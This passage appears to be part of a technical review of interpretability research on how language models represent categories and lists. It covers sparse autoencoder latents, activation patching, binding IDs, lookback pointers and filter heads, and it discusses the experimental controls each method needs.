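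Owl and eagle share the first two coordinates, which stand for "animal" and "bird". They differ by (0, 0, 2), which is at right angles to "animal". The average of many animal latents would therefore point roughly towards "animal", even if the dictionary had no "animal" latent.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models represent a broad category at right angles to the detail that distinguishes a narrower one. In their account, the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal", so a model can add or remove the information that an animal is a bird without changing how strongly it represents "animal". They tested this on hundreds of categories, using a measure of angle derived from the model's output vocabulary.

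Part of the pattern could arise because researchers estimate each category's vector from the words in it. If four unrelated words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, the average of all four has a squared length of 1/4. The average of any two of them has an inner product of 1/4 with the four-word average, so the difference between the two averages is always at right angles to the four-word average. A fair test therefore has to compare real categories with random groups of words.

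Some members of a category don't differ along separate directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Liao and colleagues used a cluster of sparse autoencoder latents to show that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2. Leask and colleagues describe the cluster's combined reconstructions of weekday names as forming a cycle. The plane of the circle represents the category, since activations for other words have only a small component in it, and the angle represents the particular day.

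If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. By Dorrell's argument, a wide dictionary would tend to have a latent for each day. Someone who read the latents' labels one at a time would find seven narrow features and miss the order of the days, which is in the angles between the features.

Averaging a list also works differently when a model represents days on a circle than when it represents animals along separate directions. The average of Monday and Wednesday points exactly at Tuesday, with 62 per cent of the length of a single day's vector. A tool that looked for the nearest day would therefore report Tuesday, which was not on the list. The average of all seven days is zero, so neither the individual days nor their category can be recovered from the plane of the circle. The category is lost entirely unless the model also represents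 "day of the week" along some other direction.

### Are features the model's basic units?

The main objection to the common practice of describing latents as the model's own concepts is that much of their form comes from the autoencoder. Dictionary size affects whether base64 gets one latent or many. The sparsity penalty keeps the "starts with S" latent from activating on some words that start with S, and the seven latents for days of the week split what may be a single circular feature. Dorrell thinks it is still unclear whether models represent information as sparse sums of directions at all.

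Bricken and colleagues reply that similar latents turn up in different models. They trained two small models on the same data from different random starting points, then trained a separate dictionary on each. For each latent in the first dictionary, they looked for the one in the second that was active on the most similar set of tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons in the same way. The two latents for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91.

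This is good evidence that the latents aren't accidents of one training run, but weaker evidence that they are basic units. Both dictionaries were trained with the same objective on the same kind of text, so they could share the same distortions. For example, both might leave out "short". Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary method itself could consistently produce these latents, and they take no position on whether models consist of features.

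A second argument relies on the model's predictions. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on the model's predictions, yet removing the Arabic latent from the activation made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. The model therefore uses the latent's direction. But removing the Einstein latent might also make related predictions worse, even though that latent seems to be a mixture of several others.

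Leask and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders can be useful without finding basic units, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. For a list of animals, a small or nested dictionary would be a reasonable way to detect the category, and a large one might reveal individual animals. Researchers who report that "the model has an owl feature" should state the dictionary's size and sparsity, because a different dictionary for the same model might not contain that feature.

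## Changing the activation to find out what the model uses

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the activation and observing the model's answers. Removing a direction usually just makes the answers worse. Copying in an activation from a run on another text can produce a specific new answer, which is much harder to explain as damage to the model.

### Copying activations between runs

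Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or patching. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used it on short texts, such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and save its activations.
2. Run it on a different text, the source, and save those activations too.
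3. Replace the original activations at a chosen position with the ones from the source.
4. Ask questions and check which text the answers fit.

If the answers still fit the original text, replacing the activations had no effect on them. If they all fit the source text instead, the replaced activations held all the information needed to answer the questions. Usually only some answers change, and those changes show what the activations contributed.

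Changing an activation also changes what later positions compute from it. To measure only what one position stores, Feng and Steinhardt froze the activations for the rest of the text at their original values.

Researchers who suspect that a model follows a particular algorithm can make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The share of cases in which the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

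### A design for eight animals

The following design is an illustration, not a reported study. Each animal is one token, and the question comes after the list.

- Original: "shark, horse, owl, wolf, frog, goat, crab, mouse,"
- Source: "eagle, deer, toad, seal, hare, duck, lion, newt,"

In every layer, the researcher replaces the vectors at the last comma with those from the source. The model then answers either "What kind of things are these?" or "What was the fourth?"

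The answer to the question about kind should still be "animals", since both lists contain animals, so this question checks that the patch hasn't broken the model. To test whether the model gets the category from the comma, the researcher needs to patch from a list of eight tools. If the answer changes to "tools", the model is getting the category from the comma. If the answer is still "animals", the model may be getting it from the animals' own positions.

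The question about the fourth animal tests for detail. The table gives the predicted answers after a patch from the other animal list. In the last column, the researcher also stops the model from attending to the rest of the list.

| Hypothesis | After the patch | After the patch, with the rest of the list blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The comma holds only the category, and the model has no other source | A guess, such as "dog" | A guess |
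| The comma holds the members, and the model reads them there | "Seal" | "Seal" |
| The comma holds the category, and the model fetches members from their own positions | "Wolf" | A guess |
| The comma holds the members, but the model prefers to fetch them from their own positions | "Wolf" | "Seal" |

A correct answer without a patch rules out the first row. If the model answers "wolf" after the patch, the last two rows are both still possible, and only blocking can distinguish them.

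### Blocking attention to the animals

To block a position, the researcher sets its attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero and redistributes its share among the remaining positions. The block should apply only to attention from tokens after the list, so that the last comma can still collect information about the animals.

The block should cover the other seven commas as well as the animals. Feng and Steinhardt found that the token right after a name also carried information about which pair the name belonged to, so the comma after "wolf" might be enough to answer the question. If the whole list is blocked except the last comma, the model can get information about the list only through that comma.

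If the model then answers "seal", the comma holds the fourth animal in a form that the model can use. A guess is harder to interpret, because the block may confuse an ordinary model, which, unlike the models trained with gist tokens, has had no practice with a similar block. The researcher can check for confusion by asking for the category under the same block, or by blocking the same number of positions in an unrelated passage.

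Asking about every position in the list would also reveal mixed cases. If the comma represents "animals, and the last one was a newt", the model under the block should answer "newt" when asked for the eighth animal but have to guess when asked for the fourth.

### Tags that link items

Most published experiments on retrieval use a list of pairs and a question about one pair. In Feng and Steinhardt's main task, replacing the activations at "France" with those for another country changed where the model placed Alice but not where it placed Bob. The information about the country was therefore at the country's own position.

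To answer, the model also has to know which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt propose that it adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair:

activation at "France" = vector for France + tag for the first pair

activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + tag for the second pair.

They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags. The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy, counting the original pairs as correct.

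| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed the pairs, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher, so the effect depended on the particular direction.

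The tags also work across tasks. With three pairs, tags estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the capitals task, compared with 0.88 for tags estimated from the capitals task itself and 0.31 for random directions. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but they also found a question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism.

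A tag identifies which pair an item belongs to but contains no information about the item itself. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of the tag is the item's place in the order, and that changing this part changes which items the model pairs. So in these tasks, the details of each item stay at that item's position, and the model adds a tag that it uses to find the item later.

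### Pointers

If the model fetches items only when it needs them, the vector at the end of a question might temporarily represent the answer's location rather than the answer itself. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found such a stage in Llama-3-70B. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

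In one example, the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is "coffee". In the source story, the right answer is "tea", which is mentioned first. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the prompt, a colon, from the source run into the original run.

When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases of this kind. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector in those layers must have meant something like "the first drink", which in the original story is beer.

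Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback. The model stores an address next to the item and computes a matching pointer at the end of the question. An attention head compares the two and copies the item forward. Prakash and colleagues found evidence of the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

A pointer is easy to mistake for a summary. A probe for drinks would probably find no specific drink in the colon's vector at layer 40, even though the model is about to give the right one. The pointer and the story together determine the answer, so the vector doesn't have to contain the word "coffee" or its meaning.

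### Finding one item among twenty

Two pairs are too few to show how precise such a pointer is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on longer lists, using texts chosen so that each hypothesis predicts a different answer.

In one example, the original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the source run into the original run.

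| What the copied vector represents | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| The place of the pair, "second" | Jam |
| The name in the question, "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to one particular word, "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

With twenty groups of items, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the right position, so the model's information about position was approximate, such as "around the tenth". To pick out the right item, it also used the name in the question or the pointer to a word.

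Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of group i:

score = a bell curve centred on the copied place + a bonus if i contains the name + a bonus if i contains the word.

The bell curve is wider for places in the middle. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version that used only an exact place scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 scored by giving every group the same probability.

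The pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself. The researchers therefore changed the source text so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the original. Copying the vector at the usual layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. Before that layer, the vector apparently held a pointer, which the model couldn't use without the word it pointed to.

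Given these results, a model asked "What was the fourth?" about a long list would probably confuse neighbouring animals, because the question gives a place but no name to match. Such errors wouldn't show that the model had forgotten the animals. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) finds that the addresses in the question's state are close together for items in the middle of a list, which would explain the confusion. It also finds that the addresses reflect position among the stated facts, not among the things mentioned.

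### Finding items by kind

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to a list of animals. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lists of objects and asked it, for example, to find the fruit. Some attention heads in the middle layers attend from the last token to whichever item fits the description.

An attention head finds matches by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. The researchers copied the queries from a prompt that asked for the fruit in one list into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. In 86 per cent of 512 cases, the model then favoured the fruit in the new list. This still worked in 80 per cent of cases when the source list contained no fruit, so the queries must represent the category "fruit" rather than a particular fruit.

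The other half of the comparison comes from the items' keys. When the researchers also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item 78 per cent of the time. So even the information that an apple is a fruit comes from the apple's own position, and the model doesn't need a summary of the list for this task.

The researchers then blocked these heads at the last token, letting them attend only to a marker at the start of the text.

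| Task | Accuracy with the filter heads blocked | Accuracy with random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Find the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Count the matching items | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model could mostly still count the matches and tell whether there were any. Both tasks concern the group as a whole, so the model might use a summary for them, but the experiment shows only that these abilities don't depend on these heads.

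Copied queries also have almost no effect if the question comes before the list, because the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result at the item's position. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the items' activations so that only one item, a wrong one, was marked as a match, and the model consistently chose it. The question therefore has to come last in the eight-animal design. Otherwise the comma might hold "wolf" only because the model had already read the question asking for the fourth animal.

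Together, these experiments are good evidence that models often leave details at the items' positions and retrieve them when needed. They are weaker evidence about what the last comma stores, because none of them tests which questions the model could answer from a single vector after the list, without access to the items.

### When a patch moves too much

A patch from another list replaces the comma's entire vector. If the model's answer changes to "seal", the cause might be the fourth animal or something else that differs between the lists. The simplest control is to patch from a list that has a seal in place of the wolf and the same other seven animals.

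Researchers also try to change one property by patching along a single direction, but this can have side effects too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes patches on tags that track objects in CodeLlama-13B. In tests without move operations, patching one kind of tag always had the intended effect on the target object but often disturbed the model's record of other objects.

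A patch along one direction can even work when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x to its output:

hidden vector = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × second coordinate + third coordinate.

The first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third does the copying. Now suppose the original input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

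2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch works perfectly even though its direction plays no part in the normal calculation. It reads the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate, then writes that difference into the second coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. An ignored "shark" coordinate could mislead a researcher in the same way if a search combined it with a dormant coordinate.

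They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched layer 8 for directions that represent which name came first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's score for the right name relative to the wrong one. If the reduction is above 100 per cent, the wrong name scores higher on average.

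| What the patch replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and replacing the whole MLP activation had a slightly negative effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

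### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term. They think that such directions reveal real facts about how networks distribute information and that the check can also reject good directions.

Their example is the third coordinate of the tiny network, the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), for which they calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues define patches for directions of length 1, and scaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 after the same removal and scaling, so the tiny network can't show whether the check works.

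Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the GPT-2 experiment is that the patch with an effect of 46.7 per cent changed only 4.2 per cent of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to the same task, and that three parts with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

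Both groups nevertheless get similar results. Wu and colleagues' search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 70 per cent in the residual stream at that layer and 4 per cent in the MLP. The dispute is mostly about how to describe the MLP direction, and it gives little reason to doubt patches of the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual knowledge in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only carry over the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting the direction to many examples and testing it on others. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does this for binding tags, estimating them from half of the entities and testing them on the other half.

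### Maps that fit any algorithm

To claim that a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a map between its activations and the algorithm's variables, such as "the place of the animal in question". Most studies use linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity.

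A list of animals shows roughly how this could happen. If every list gives a different vector, a complex map could work like a lookup table, identifying the list from the vector and returning "fourth animal: wolf" even if the network never uses that animal. After a swap, the map could pick whichever vector leads to the answer that the algorithm predicts. The map itself would then produce the match with the algorithm, much as a large probe can memorise random tags.

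Sutter and colleagues conclude that such tests mean little without an assumption about how networks encode information. They see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers can at least choose the kind of map in advance and test it on new animals. They could also fit the same kind of map to a deliberately wrong algorithm, such as one that reports the animal two places later. If the wrong algorithm fits equally well, the right algorithm's fit is not evidence that the model uses it.

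Simple maps can also understate a mechanism. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026) warns that its linear estimates may do this if the mechanism is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces. Copying whole vectors, as in the eight-animal design, avoids this problem because it doesn't need a fitted map.

### When a patch changes nothing

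If the answer stays the same after a patch, the model may have another copy of the information. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that patching one filter head often didn't change the answer, because other heads counteracted it. They therefore searched for a set of heads to patch at the same time, and used 79 heads for the task of finding one item.

A patch can also fail because it replaces only half of a mechanism. In some of Prakash and colleagues' stories, a sentence states whether one character can see what the other does. Between layers 24 and 31, patching that sentence alone or the question and answer tokens alone had no effect on the answer, but patching both changed it. The researchers suggest that each single patch left an address from one run and a pointer from the other, and the two didn't match.

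A researcher who gets "wolf" after patching the last comma should therefore also patch the fourth animal and the comma after it, first without the last comma and then with it. If the answer changes to "seal" only when all three are patched, the model has more than one copy. Blocking attention to the rest of the list tests the last comma's copy separately.

When changing an activation doesn't change the model's answer, even a well-controlled result applies only to the question asked. A model might not use the information about "wolf" in the comma's vector when someone asks for the fourth animal, but might use it to avoid repeating "wolf" when it continues the list.
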